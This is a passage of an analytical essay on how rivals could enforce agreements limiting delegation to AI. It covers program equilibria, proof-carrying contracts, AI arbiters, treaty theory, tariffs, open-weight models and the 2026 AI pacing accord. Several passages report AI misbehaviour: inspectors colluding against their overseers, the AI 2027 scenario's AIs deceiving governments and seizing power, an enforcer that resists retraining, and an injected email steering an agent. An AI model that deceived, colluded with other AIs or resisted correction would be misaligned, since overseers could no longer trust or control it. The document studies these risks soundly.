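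*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a simpler program, which usually simulates its rival and copies the result but occasionally shows restraint without running a simulation. If it skips the simulation 5 percent of the time, two such programs simulate each other about twenty levels deep on average before one does so, and every level above copies its restraint. With three companies, each simulation starts nearly two more, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes, so the simulations multiply instead of dying out. A pact that included a third freight company would need a different design.

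### Whether the program on show is the one that runs

All of this assumes that each company can read the program its rival will actually run. Tennenholtz's shared computer ensures this by running both programs, but he notes that a different system may carry out the actions they choose. A freight company could submit the agreed program, which would choose restraint, and still use other software to sign contracts.

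Schlegel and Sun (2025) warn in *Conditional Recall* that the approach has problems when a party cannot inspect all the code, or when someone can change it after inspection. Hardware attestation could expose such a change, but researchers have broken into secure chips, for instance by measuring how long operations take.

Even an imperfect check can deter a company from switching programs. Suppose the check catches a switched program with probability p, in time for the rival to delegate too. A company that switches gets 4 if it is not caught and 1 if it is, or 4 − 3p on average. This is less than the 3 it would earn honestly whenever p exceeds one third. If the lone delegator's payoff were 10 instead of 4, p would have to exceed 78 percent.

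AI models are also much harder to read than a two-sentence program. Their behavior depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like lines of code, so even a rival with a complete copy of the model would have to rely largely on tests. Researchers have therefore studied programs that know less about each other. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), programs cooperate with others that are similar but not identical. Duclaux and colleagues gave each program only a belief about which program it faced and found that cooperation increased as these beliefs became more informative.

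They see this mainly as a danger, because AI systems that know more about each other may also find it easier to collude against their overseers. So if the freight companies use two AI inspectors from different suppliers, they should keep the inspectors from examining each other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language models that could read each other's programs behaved both cooperatively and deceptively.

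### Contracts that carry themselves out

A self-executing contract can block a breach instead of punishing it. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi designed one for AI agents in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026). The agent works inside a sealed system called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through it. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

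In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may spend at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. Later, a fraudulent email prompts it to try to send the passport to a stranger. It cannot produce a valid proof for either action, so neither happens. The Airlock holds €300 from the start and pays it to the agency once the agent proves that it has booked the hotels and obtained the visa. The family cannot withhold the money.

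An Airlock for the freight pact could refuse to send out any contract above $50,000 without a director's signature. This limit would hold whether the company's software was loyal, careless or hostile, because Ciliberto and colleagues proved that their guarantee applies to any agent, as long as the Airlock and its description of the outside world are sound. But the company could still make deals through another system, and no formula can establish whether a director who signed had really made the decision.

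For questions like this, the parties to a proof-carrying contract appoint an "expert", such as an AI model with a fixed prompt, "whose verdict counts as the truth". In the travel contract, the expert rates the hotels. In the freight pact, it would judge whether the directors were still making the decisions, which is likely to be the companies' main dispute.

### An arbiter that both sides build

The companies could build such a judge together. Each could contribute training data and test the judge in secret, as they would with an AI inspector. Each could then place a deposit under the judge's control. With a detection chance of 0.8, a deposit of 1.25 or a little more from each company would be enough to deter cheating, and the judge could collect it without going to court.

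An arbiter that cannot punish companies for leaving would achieve little. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) compares intermediaries that can punish players who leave with intermediaries that cannot. In a game like the freight table, both companies still delegate to an intermediary that cannot punish them. An intermediary with that power can sustain joint restraint, but it can also sustain any other outcome that gives each company a payoff of at least 1. An arbiter with its own aims could therefore favor one company heavily before the other had reason to leave.

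States may have no deposit large enough to deter them, or nowhere to keep it that both consider safe. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) suggests that rivals could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise between them, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. This would address the commitment problem that Fearon described, because the systems could hold a country to its promise even after that country had grown stronger.

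A milder option is for each state to keep its own AI agents but design them to obey the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that other states would need intrusive access to check how a government used and instructed its agents, and that the agents might exploit loopholes in the treaty.

### Replacing both sides' AI

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the leading American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a treaty in 2028 and design a new system, Consensus-1, to enforce it. This duty takes priority over any later order or attempt to retrain the system. Both countries then gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only AI bound by the treaty.

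Because the replacement is gradual, neither country has to disarm first. *AI 2027* explains that if a country breaks the treaty when 30 percent of its infrastructure runs Consensus-1, it has to fight that 30 percent as well as everything its rival has. The countries also don't need to find every hidden data center beforehand, because once Consensus-1 runs most of their chips, it will look for the rest.

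The scenario has two endings, and Consensus-1 betrays somebody in both. In one, the American AI is loyal but the Chinese AI is not. The Chinese AI tells its leaders about a decoy treaty and hides the real deal from them, and in 2030 AI systems on both sides help to topple the Chinese government. In the other ending, neither AI is loyal. They design Consensus-1 to serve themselves, and it kills almost everyone. These are stories, so they do not show how likely such a betrayal is. They do make clear that both governments need AI they can trust before they let it design an enforcer, because one loyal system was not enough in the first ending.

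The scenario team recommends neither ending. In July 2026 it published a policy proposal, Plan A, which relies on more familiar tools. *Introducing Plan A* proposes that the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, know where all existing chips are, and keep them in data centers that both countries audit.

### How long an AI enforcer could last

Governments and treaties change partly because leaders die, supporters rebel and new generations want different things. Finnveden and colleagues argue that sufficiently advanced AI could remove these causes. An institution could store copies of its AI's goals in many places and use error correction to keep them intact. When it faced an unfamiliar case, it could start a fresh copy of the original AI and ask for a ruling, or take a majority vote of many copies. If nine copies each had an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging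 a case, the majority would be wrong less than once in 1,000 cases.

Finnveden and colleagues think that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and allowed it to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They assume that AI can do any task as well as a person and that the alignment problem has been solved. They are more confident that the institution could preserve a record of its goals than that its AI systems would never drift from them. They do not claim that people will build such an institution.

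The freight companies need an enforcer for only five years, but they would still benefit from one that kept returning to its original instructions. Leeds mill owners could befriend a factory inspector or wait for his successor, but neither tactic would work on such an enforcer. A majority vote among the nine copies corrects only random errors, though. If the companies gave every copy the same badly drafted rule, all nine would apply it for as long as the pact lasted.

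### Gaps and mistakes in the rules

No contract covers every case, and courts and shared norms help fill the gaps. In 2019 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared the goals people give AI systems to these incomplete contracts. Ciliberto and colleagues cite their work when they concede that enforcement cannot repair a badly written agreement.

Suppose a storm closes the main road and a hospital urgently needs oxygen. The only suitable truck belongs to a freight company whose directors are all on a plane, and the pact forbids the company's software to sign the $60,000 contract without them. A human judge would probably excuse a breach. An Airlock would block the contract, and the hospital would have to wait. An arbiter with discretion could allow the contract, but it would be adding an emergency exception that neither board had ratified. If the arbiter filled 20 such gaps a year,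 a five-year pact would end up with 100 rules that no director wrote.

Automatic punishment can also turn a trivial mistake into a disaster. Under Tennenholtz's rule, the companies refrain from delegating only if their programs match exactly. If an engineer at one company corrected a spelling mistake in its program, both companies would start delegating. In 1833 Parliament let factory inspectors waive fines, which invited favoritism but also let them overlook harmless errors. The companies would have to write such leniency into the enforcer in advance, and a company could then cheat by making a violation look like one of the exceptions.

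### Rushing to commit first

Tennenholtz's players submit their programs at the same time. In practice, one company might publish its program first and make it impossible to change. Suppose joint restraint is worth 6 in total, and the first company commits to restraint only if the second accepts 1.8, keeping 4.2 for itself. The second company does better by accepting than by racing, so each company wants to publish first. If both demand 4.2 at the same moment, they deadlock, as two stubborn negotiating agents would.

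In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, called this problem a commitment race. Parties that hurry to commit first have little time to consider whether the commitment is wise. The freight boards' eight-week ratification procedure would be far too slow. A company might refuse to read its rival's program, so that the rival would gain nothing by publishing first. Then neither company could rely on the transparency that made cooperation possible.

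The companies could instruct their joint enforcer to recognize only commitments that both boards have signed. But a company could still bind itself by some other means, such as promising a bank a large payment if it ever accepts less than 4.2. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* points to research on "safe Pareto improvements", which limit commitments in ways that cannot leave any party worse off. For example, the companies could let their agents bargain as before but replace the race that follows a deadlock with something less harmful. They would then have to make sure that the agents did not become more stubborn because deadlock would do less harm.

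### Delegating the power to punish

The freight boards want a pact because they want people to keep making the important decisions. If AI enforces the pact, the boards give up the decision about whom to punish and when, and all the other important decisions may depend on that one.

Supporters of AI enforcement can reply that the boards would lose more control in a race than under a pact. Software might make all 10,000 of a company's monthly decisions in a race, while an enforcer might settle ten disputes a month under a pact. The enforcer could also be limited to reading records and seizing deposits, with no power to set prices or change the pact. Both companies would control the enforcer, whereas neither controls its rival's software in a race.

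Counting decisions is too generous to the enforcer, because one bad ruling could matter more than thousands of price quotes, so it is better to compare what each side stands to lose. If the payoffs in the freight table are monthly, five years of restraint are worth 180 to each company and five years of racing are worth 60. Even if the enforcer might fail completely and leave the company with nothing, the pact is still the better choice unless the chance of failure exceeds two thirds. A court could also order the companies to switch off a faulty enforcer, so the supporters' reply is convincing in the companies' case.

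A failed enforcer with military power could do far more damage to a state. If failure left the state with −1,000 instead of zero, the pact would be worth signing only if the chance of failure were below about 10 percent. But if the race itself had a 5 percent chance of ending equally badly, the state could accept up to about a 15 percent chance of failure. These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones well. An enforcer that has to defeat an army also cannot have narrow powers, so the reply is weakest for the states that most need an enforcer.

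States could limit the power they hand over by having the enforcer only release one party from its promise of restraint if the other breaks the pact. This is no more than Tennenholtz's programs do, and it requires no power to attack anyone. With the freight payoffs, it is enough whenever the chance of detecting a breach in time exceeds one third. It fails if the first party to cheat can win outright, because the other would be released only after it had lost.

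### Safeguards and what they cost

Each safeguard against a faulty enforcer might also help a party that wants to cheat.

| Safeguard | Main benefit | Effect on credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Human appeal | People can overturn a bad ruling | Falls if a cheat profits during the appeal |
| Sunset clause | A bad pact eventually ends | Falls as the end date approaches |
| Amendment by joint vote | The parties can correct the rules | Falls little, though a strong party may press a weak one for changes |
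| Graduated penalties | A false alarm does limited harm | Falls if the first penalty is too small |
| Shutdown that needs both parties | They can stop a faulty enforcer | Falls little, since a cheat cannot act alone |

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends naming arbitrators and allowing time to cancel high-value deals between AI agents, but warns that this works "only at human speed". Suppose an appeal takes three months and the freight company keeps delegating until it ends. The company gains 3 instead of 1, so with a detection chance of 0.8, the penalty must exceed 3.75 instead of 1.25 to deter it. The pact could solve this by charging a penalty for each month of the breach and holding the money until the appeal ends. That would not help if the penalty were a military strike, because a strike can't be undone if the appeal succeeds.

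A sunset clause ends the pact on a fixed date unless both parties renew it. If the only punishment is future retaliation, a company has no reason to comply in the last month. The arbiter can prevent this by holding the deposits until after a final inspection. Each company would still have a reason to prepare software for the day after the pact ends, and the better-prepared one could demand more in return for renewing.

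A joint vote would let the parties fix a mistake without letting either escape alone. Consensus-1 seems to lack this safeguard, since it puts the treaty above any later order, presumably even one from both governments. *Article VIII*, part of a draft treaty restricting AI research, instead lets a technical body change the definitions of banned research. This is quicker than a vote of all the parties but gives them less say over what they have agreed to.

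Graduated penalties are useful because even a good inspector sometimes accuses a compliant company. If 5 percent of inspections of compliant companies end in a false accusation, such a company loses an average of 0.4 per inspection under a fixed penalty of 8, but less than 0.08 under a first penalty of 1.5. With a detection chance of 0.8, a first penalty of 1.5 is still just enough to deter a first breach, and later penalties can rise steeply. A first penalty of 0.5 would let every company profit from cheating once.

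If either company could shut down the enforcer alone, a company that was cheating would do so as soon as it was accused. Requiring both to agree would leave a wrongly accused company dependent on a rival that might be benefiting from the mistake. The companies could instead let either one pause the enforcer, provided that a pause releases both from the pact. A company that paused it to cheat would then face a rival that was also free to delegate, and would get a payoff of 1 instead of 3.

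States would also have to be strong enough to carry out a shutdown. Suppose military strength adds up, and one country has 60 while the other has 40. An enforcer needs more than 20 to help the weaker country defeat the stronger, but less than 100 so that the two countries together can overpower it. If the countries instead have 95 and 5, the enforcer needs more than 90. It would then be almost as strong as both countries combined, and the weaker one could do little to help stop it.

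## Holdouts, non-signatories and scattered users

The freight pact binds only the two companies that signed it, however reliable its enforcer is. A third company can still delegate freely and take customers from both.

### How much outside delegation restarts the race

Suppose outsiders reduce each member's payoff by x for as long as the members hold back. A member that keeps the pact gets 3 − x. If it cheats, it wins the lost customers back and gets 4, so the expected penalty pF must exceed 1 + x instead of 1. When x reaches 1, the necessary penalty has doubled. Once x passes 2, penalties no longer help, because both members would do better in the race, where they get 1 each, and will agree to end the pact.

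One strong holdout, meaning a competitor that refuses to join, may be enough to push x past 2. Among technology companies, Microsoft and Amazon are large enough to matter, and neither signed the White House accord. Between states, the limit can be even lower, because if a rival could win a war by delegating military decisions, the others cannot safely let it delegate any.

Small companies may stay out to free-ride, benefiting from the members' restraint without restraining themselves. Each does little damage alone, but if each lowers a member's payoff by 0.1, ten of them double the necessary penalty, and more than twenty end the pact.

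Some users are too scattered to sign an agreement. If 100,000 self-employed drivers would together cost each member 2 by all letting an app price their jobs, the necessary penalty doubles once half of them do so. Only competitors affect this penalty, since a bakery that lets software order its flour takes no freight customers. An agreement meant to keep people in charge of a whole economy would have to cover the bakery too.

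Members have to bargain with a strong holdout or deter it. They can penalize free-riders for staying out. Nobody can negotiate with 100,000 drivers, so members would have to work through whoever supplies, insures or pays them.

### Why agreements stay small or shallow

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett concluded that when many countries share a resource, a treaty can achieve little more than the countries would without cooperating. He starts from the fact that no court can make a country join a treaty or stay in it.

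*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives an example that happens to match the freight table once 1 is added to every payoff, and it also shows what changes with more players. Suppose there are five freight companies, each starting with 1. Each company that restrains adds 3 to every company's payoff, including its own, but loses 4 by doing so. If all five restrain, each gets 12. If one leaves, it gets 13 and the other four get 9 each. The four could punish it by delegating too, but they would then get only 1 each, so they keep restraining. A second company can then leave for the same reason, and then a third. The departures stop when two members remain, because if one of them left, the other would stop restraining too. Those two get 3 each, while the three outsiders get 7 each.

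In another of Barrett's examples, 150 countries can all keep cooperating. Each gives up 149 through restraint and receives 150 if all cooperate, a net gain of only 1. If one country left, the others would gain nothing by continuing, so their threat to stop cooperating is believable and nobody leaves. Barrett finds more generally that full cooperation among many countries lasts only when they gain little from it. When the gains are large, members would lose too much by ending their own restraint to punish a country that left.

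A numerical example from FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, shows how much can be lost when countries stay out of a treaty. Ten identical countries each get 3,800 without a treaty and would get 20,000 if all of them cooperated. The largest stable treaty has three members, who get 4,600 each while outsiders get 6,200. That treaty achieves about 12 percent of the gain possible from full cooperation.

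Barrett also found that deterring free-riders is the harder problem, and that solving it also secures compliance. The worst a member can do by cheating is to act as though it had left, so a threat that keeps countries from leaving also keeps them from cheating. This weakens the claim that aligned AI can end races through enforceable agreements, because cheaper inspections and automatic penalties work on parties that have signed but give nobody a reason to sign.

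AI might also help by making punishments binding. Barrett's result depends on members being free to reconsider a punishment that hurts them. Five freight companies could instead submit programs, like Tennenholtz's, that show restraint only if all five do. Leaving would then cut a company's payoff from 12 to 1, and the companies could not renegotiate the punishment. But this fails if one company publicly commits to staying out before the others submit their programs. The other four would then do better to write programs for a pact of four, which gives them 9 each, than to insist on five and get 1 each.

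These models also assume that the parties are identical and that the only punishment is to stop cooperating. Real members can punish outsiders in other ways, for instance by restricting trade.

### What a tariff can do

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed that countries with a minimum carbon price charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries without one. In his simulations of 15 regions, no region joined a club that had no tariff. In one case where all the other rich countries had joined at a carbon price of $25 a ton, joining would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year with no tariff, but a 4 percent tariff would make joining worth $44.1 billion a year. Much of that gain would come from the tariffs the United States could charge countries still outside the club.

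Clubs with a higher carbon price needed higher tariffs. At $50 a ton, a tariff of about 5 percent achieved nearly all the possible gains. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not get every region to join. With mid-range tariffs, the $100 club produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 club, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff. Similarly, a very strict limit on delegation could produce less restraint than a moderate one.

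The same trade-off shows up for a single company. Suppose a foreign freight company saves 5 percent of its sales by delegating freely, and 60 percent of its sales go to customers in member countries. If it has to absorb a tariff t on those sales, staying out costs it 0.6t. Joining is worthwhile when

0.6t > 5%, or t > 8.3%.

If only 20 percent of a company's sales go to members, the tariff must exceed 25 percent. In either case, the tariff must be twice as high if the company can pass half of it on to customers without losing any of them.

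With a tariff fixed at 10 percent, this company will join only if members buy more than half of its output. Each country that joins raises that share for everyone still outside, so a club may keep growing once it reaches a certain size but fail to attract members before then.

Nordhaus optimistically assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and later work points to a higher tariff. In a model by Bourany (2024), the best achievable club imposes a 50 percent tariff on outsiders and still leaves out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran, which all sell fossil fuels. Countries whose companies gain most from delegating to AI could be similarly hard to bring into an agreement.

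### The ozone treaty's trade ban

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. According to UNEP's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*, it has been universally ratified, with 198 parties, and has eliminated 99 percent of the chemicals it covers.

The treaty gave countries a strong reason to join. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. They also had to restrict trade in products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that members never had to carry out these bans, because the threat was enough. The threat was credible partly because the bans protected members from losing production to countries outside the treaty.

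It also helped that rich countries paid poorer ones to switch, through a fund that had received nearly $5.1 billion by May 2023. Paying small free-riders can be simpler than punishing them. In the tariff example, paying the foreign freight company slightly more than 5 percent of its sales would get it to join, no matter where it sold its services, but other companies might then stay out until someone paid them too.

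The precedent is weaker than it looks from the membership figure. Barrett notes that the companies making the harmful chemicals were also best placed to sell the substitutes, and that for rich countries a ban was worth adopting even if no other country did. Rich countries were therefore hardly in a race, whereas the freight companies are, because each gains by delegating regardless of what the others do.

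Delegation is also much harder to stop at a border. The treaty's negotiators considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a banned solvent. Experts decided this was impractical. A freight quote presents the same problem because it looks the same whether a director or a program set the price.

A uniform tariff on every company from a non-member country avoids that problem, but it also penalizes companies that keep people in charge. Article 4 lets members trade normally with a non-member that fully complies with the treaty and submits data to prove it. A similar exemption could spare a foreign freight company the tariff if it opened its decision log to inspectors, even if its government never signed.

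### Models that anyone can download

If companies abroad are hard to reach, members might try to control the software. A few developers make the strongest models, and they could agree, for instance, that their models will refuse to sign a freight contract above $50,000 without a director's approval. But companies can instead use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

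*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated on December 3 that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

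These figures depend on the test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, so the private tests could be a better guide to ordinary work.

Even by the longer estimates, a limit on leading developers would work for less than a year, because a company could then get the same ability without the restriction. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that no lab can enforce a safeguard once people have downloaded the model. It cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and risky biology tasks it was given.

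Much delegation involves no delay, because it doesn't require the world's best model. A freight company can keep using any suitable model it has already downloaded to quote prices for moving furniture. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread in repetitive work such as business back-office automation, which companies would be likely to delegate early. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less, so a self-employed driver may soon need no supplier.

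### Whether followers depend on leaders

If the leading developers stopped improving their models, the followers might catch up in about three months, or they might slow down too. The outcome depends partly on how much the followers rely on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

American companies and security agencies have accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), the Chinese commentator 佘宗明 (She Zongming) reports that some people go further and attribute the open models' breakthroughs to distillation alone.

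Moonshot, which makes Kimi, attributes the improvement in its K3 model to its own architecture. 佘 argues that K3.1 Pro supports this claim, because it was better than K3 even though American developers had strengthened their defenses against distillation in the meantime. This is some evidence that Chinese models don't rely entirely on copying, but it covers only a few months, and Moonshot could have collected outputs earlier or found a way past the defenses.

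Both accounts could be partly right. If followers would advance at half their present speed without new outputs to learn from, they would need about six months to close a three-month gap. A follower would still overtake leaders who paused alone, but it would take twice as long as the lag suggests.

### Control points that reach non-signatories

Companies outside an agreement may still depend on its members for chips, money and customers. The Montreal Protocol used this kind of leverage by requiring members to stop offering new credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help non-members produce the banned chemicals.

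| Control point | What it bears on | How members could use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Model-building | Limit sales by the few makers of advanced chips | Running a pricing model takes very few chips |
| Cloud services | Both | Refuse or set conditions for customers | Customers can use their own computers |
| Insurance | Delegation | Exclude losses from decisions no person reviewed | Insurers may prefer software if it causes fewer losses |
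| Government procurement | Delegation | Buy only from companies that keep people in charge | Misses companies that never sell to governments |
| Payment systems | Delegation | Require a named person to approve large payments | Shows who approved the payment, not who made the decision |
| Liability | Mainly delegation | Make companies pay more for harm from unreviewed decisions | Needs a victim who can prove harm |

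Chips are the easiest of these to control, but controlling them would help least here. A shortage would slow the training of stronger models and so limit what companies could later gain by delegating. It would not affect a freight company that already rents or owns a model good enough to run its pricing.

Insurance could reach further than a treaty. The 100,000 drivers will never sign a pact, but they need insurance for their trucks, so a law that binds a few dozen insurers would reach nearly all of them. But premiums would have to be high to work. If a company spends 4 percent of its sales on insurance and saves 5 percent by delegating, then delegating must more than double its premium before it prefers to keep people in charge. An insurer has no reason of its own to care whether directors feel in control, so it will not charge that much unless unreviewed decisions cause such losses or the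 law requires it.

Procurement suits the problem better because the buyer chooses what to value. A government that spends heavily on freight can demand to see a bidder's decision log, much as the clothing brands in Bangladesh demanded to see their suppliers' buildings. Private customers could do the same, but many would prefer the faster quote.

Payment systems cover almost everyone but reveal very little. If a bank requires a person to approve every transfer above $50,000, a company can hire someone to approve them all. Using banks this way also gives strong rivals a reason to build their own payment system, which would weaken the threat next time.

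Liability works best when a decision hurts someone identifiable, such as a driver whom software sends out in an ice storm. The boards' loss of control harms nobody who could sue over it. A court could fine a foreign company only if the company had assets the court could seize.

All these measures work better against a small company that depends on members for something. They do much less against a large state that makes its own chips, insures its own companies and buys most of what they produce.

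### Whether a few powerful states are enough

This theory gives some support to Carl Shulman's argument that a handful of governments could force a slowdown. In Barrett's model, two parties can always sustain full cooperation, because neither can leave without ending it. Powerful states can also pass laws that bind every company and driver inside their borders without needing their signatures. If these states buy most of the world's exports, a tariff of about 10 percent could be enough to bring in companies that save 5 percent by delegating.

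But Barrett found that even three parties can be too many, and the two that matter most may not reach an agreement. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, thinks a global pause in AI development is impossible without China and that China is unlikely to take part. He quotes Anthropic's warning that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", since whoever continues in secret could take the lead.

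Dasdan argues that AI is harder to coordinate on than nuclear weapons were, partly because entering the race is cheaper and civilian uses are harder to separate from military ones. He points to the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years while diplomats discussed limits on them. This example supports his view for states at war, but they have more to lose by holding back than almost anyone else.

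A small club of powerful states may also lack legitimacy. Barrett recalls that when Britain brought climate change to the United Nations Security Council, many countries without a seat were angry that a few governments might decide for everybody. He warns that using harsh trade penalties to support a deal others think unfair could start a trade war. Threats of harsher penalties are also less believable, because the penalties usually hurt the countries that impose them.

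Trade threats can change the policy of even the strongest state. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President George W. Bush withdrew the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. A similar threat might persuade a powerful country to require its freight companies to keep people in charge. It would be much less likely to work on a government that believed its army would lose a war by waiting for human decisions.

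## Keeping agreements in step with AI progress

A pact can cover every rival and still fail because its terms were written for older AI. Suppose the freight companies forbid their software to sign contracts, set prices or dismiss drivers. A year later, a new release can decide which cities a company should serve, and the pact has no clause about that. If the boards need two years to add one, the pact will always limit software that both companies have stopped using.

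Rivals have little experience with agreements on how fast to delegate. But in the second half of 2026, AI developers tried to agree on pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. Their task was easier than that of most rivals, because only a few companies can build the strongest models and most of their leaders said they wanted to slow down. Their attempt therefore gives a fair idea of how quickly willing rivals can act.

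### Six months from a proposal to the first dates

Scientific American reported that on June 4, 2026, Anthropic called for "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The company was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human input.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They argued that no company or country could easily slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone down did not exist yet. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask it to use them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were less pessimistic in *How to pace the US frontier*. They thought Washington could order American companies to slow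 down almost immediately, though preparation would make the order more effective and reduce its drawbacks.

In an essay published on September 12, Amodei proposed a three-step plan: first, embedded evaluators; second, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies; and third, an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Elon Musk endorsed the essay about an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI by early afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that evening, though Hassabis added that the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government.

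Amodei accepted that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he also ranked possible deals between governments by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. Two weeks later, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI risks, with the next exchange due by November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both steps are easier than any of the deals Amodei ranked.

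The White House accord followed on September 29. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) traces it to a conversation at a state dinner the week before. President Trump signed the one-page text with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. The accord contained four commitments but no penalties or dates.

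The dates were announced on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to convene an independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The task force that arranged the dates has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

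Drafting the accord took only about a week, but the companies then needed 65 days to agree on dates, and they have 93 days from signing to hire an auditor. The best open-weight model trails the best closed ones by about that long, so a follower could reach the level the leaders had at signing before any auditor starts work. The accord also went quickly because it left out anything the companies would have fought over, including any duty to slow down.

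### A waiting period of 14 days, or 90

On November 30, Amodei proposed an outline for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set capability thresholds to block models whose safety had not improved to match their abilities. The new idea was a speed limit that would bar a developer from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing it. A government agency could extend the wait.

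Anthropic adopted a 14-day version on its own, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow. The company also postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei calls these steps experiments and considers six weeks a lot when the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart.

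Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait for each AI generation is absurdly short. If AI needs six more generations to escape its developers' control, as he supposes, such waits would delay that by 84 days. The waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Both estimates are probably too high, because developers could keep doing research with their older models during each wait.

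The difference between 14 days and 90 is a rough measure of how much waiting time is lost without an agreement. Anthropic may think it can safely wait two weeks alone but not three months, although it may also just want to try a short wait first. Häggström rejects this reasoning because he believes a company on course to destroy the world should stop whatever its rivals do. If he is right, the lack of an agreement doesn't excuse Anthropic from stopping, but his argument gives OpenAI no reason to wait with it.

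### How long binding rules took

California's SB 53 was the first of the state laws. A senator introduced it in January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits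 of large developers, but the audits don't start until 2028. The six companies that signed the White House accord have therefore promised to hire auditors at least a year before Illinois requires audits, though Illinois will be able to act against a company that doesn't comply.

State penalties may be too small to deter violations. The RAISE Act's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. The smallest company the law covers, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in that much every 17.5 hours. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes it in every ten and a half minutes. If the state detects 80 percent of violations, the fine deters only companies that expect to gain less than $800,000 from a violation.

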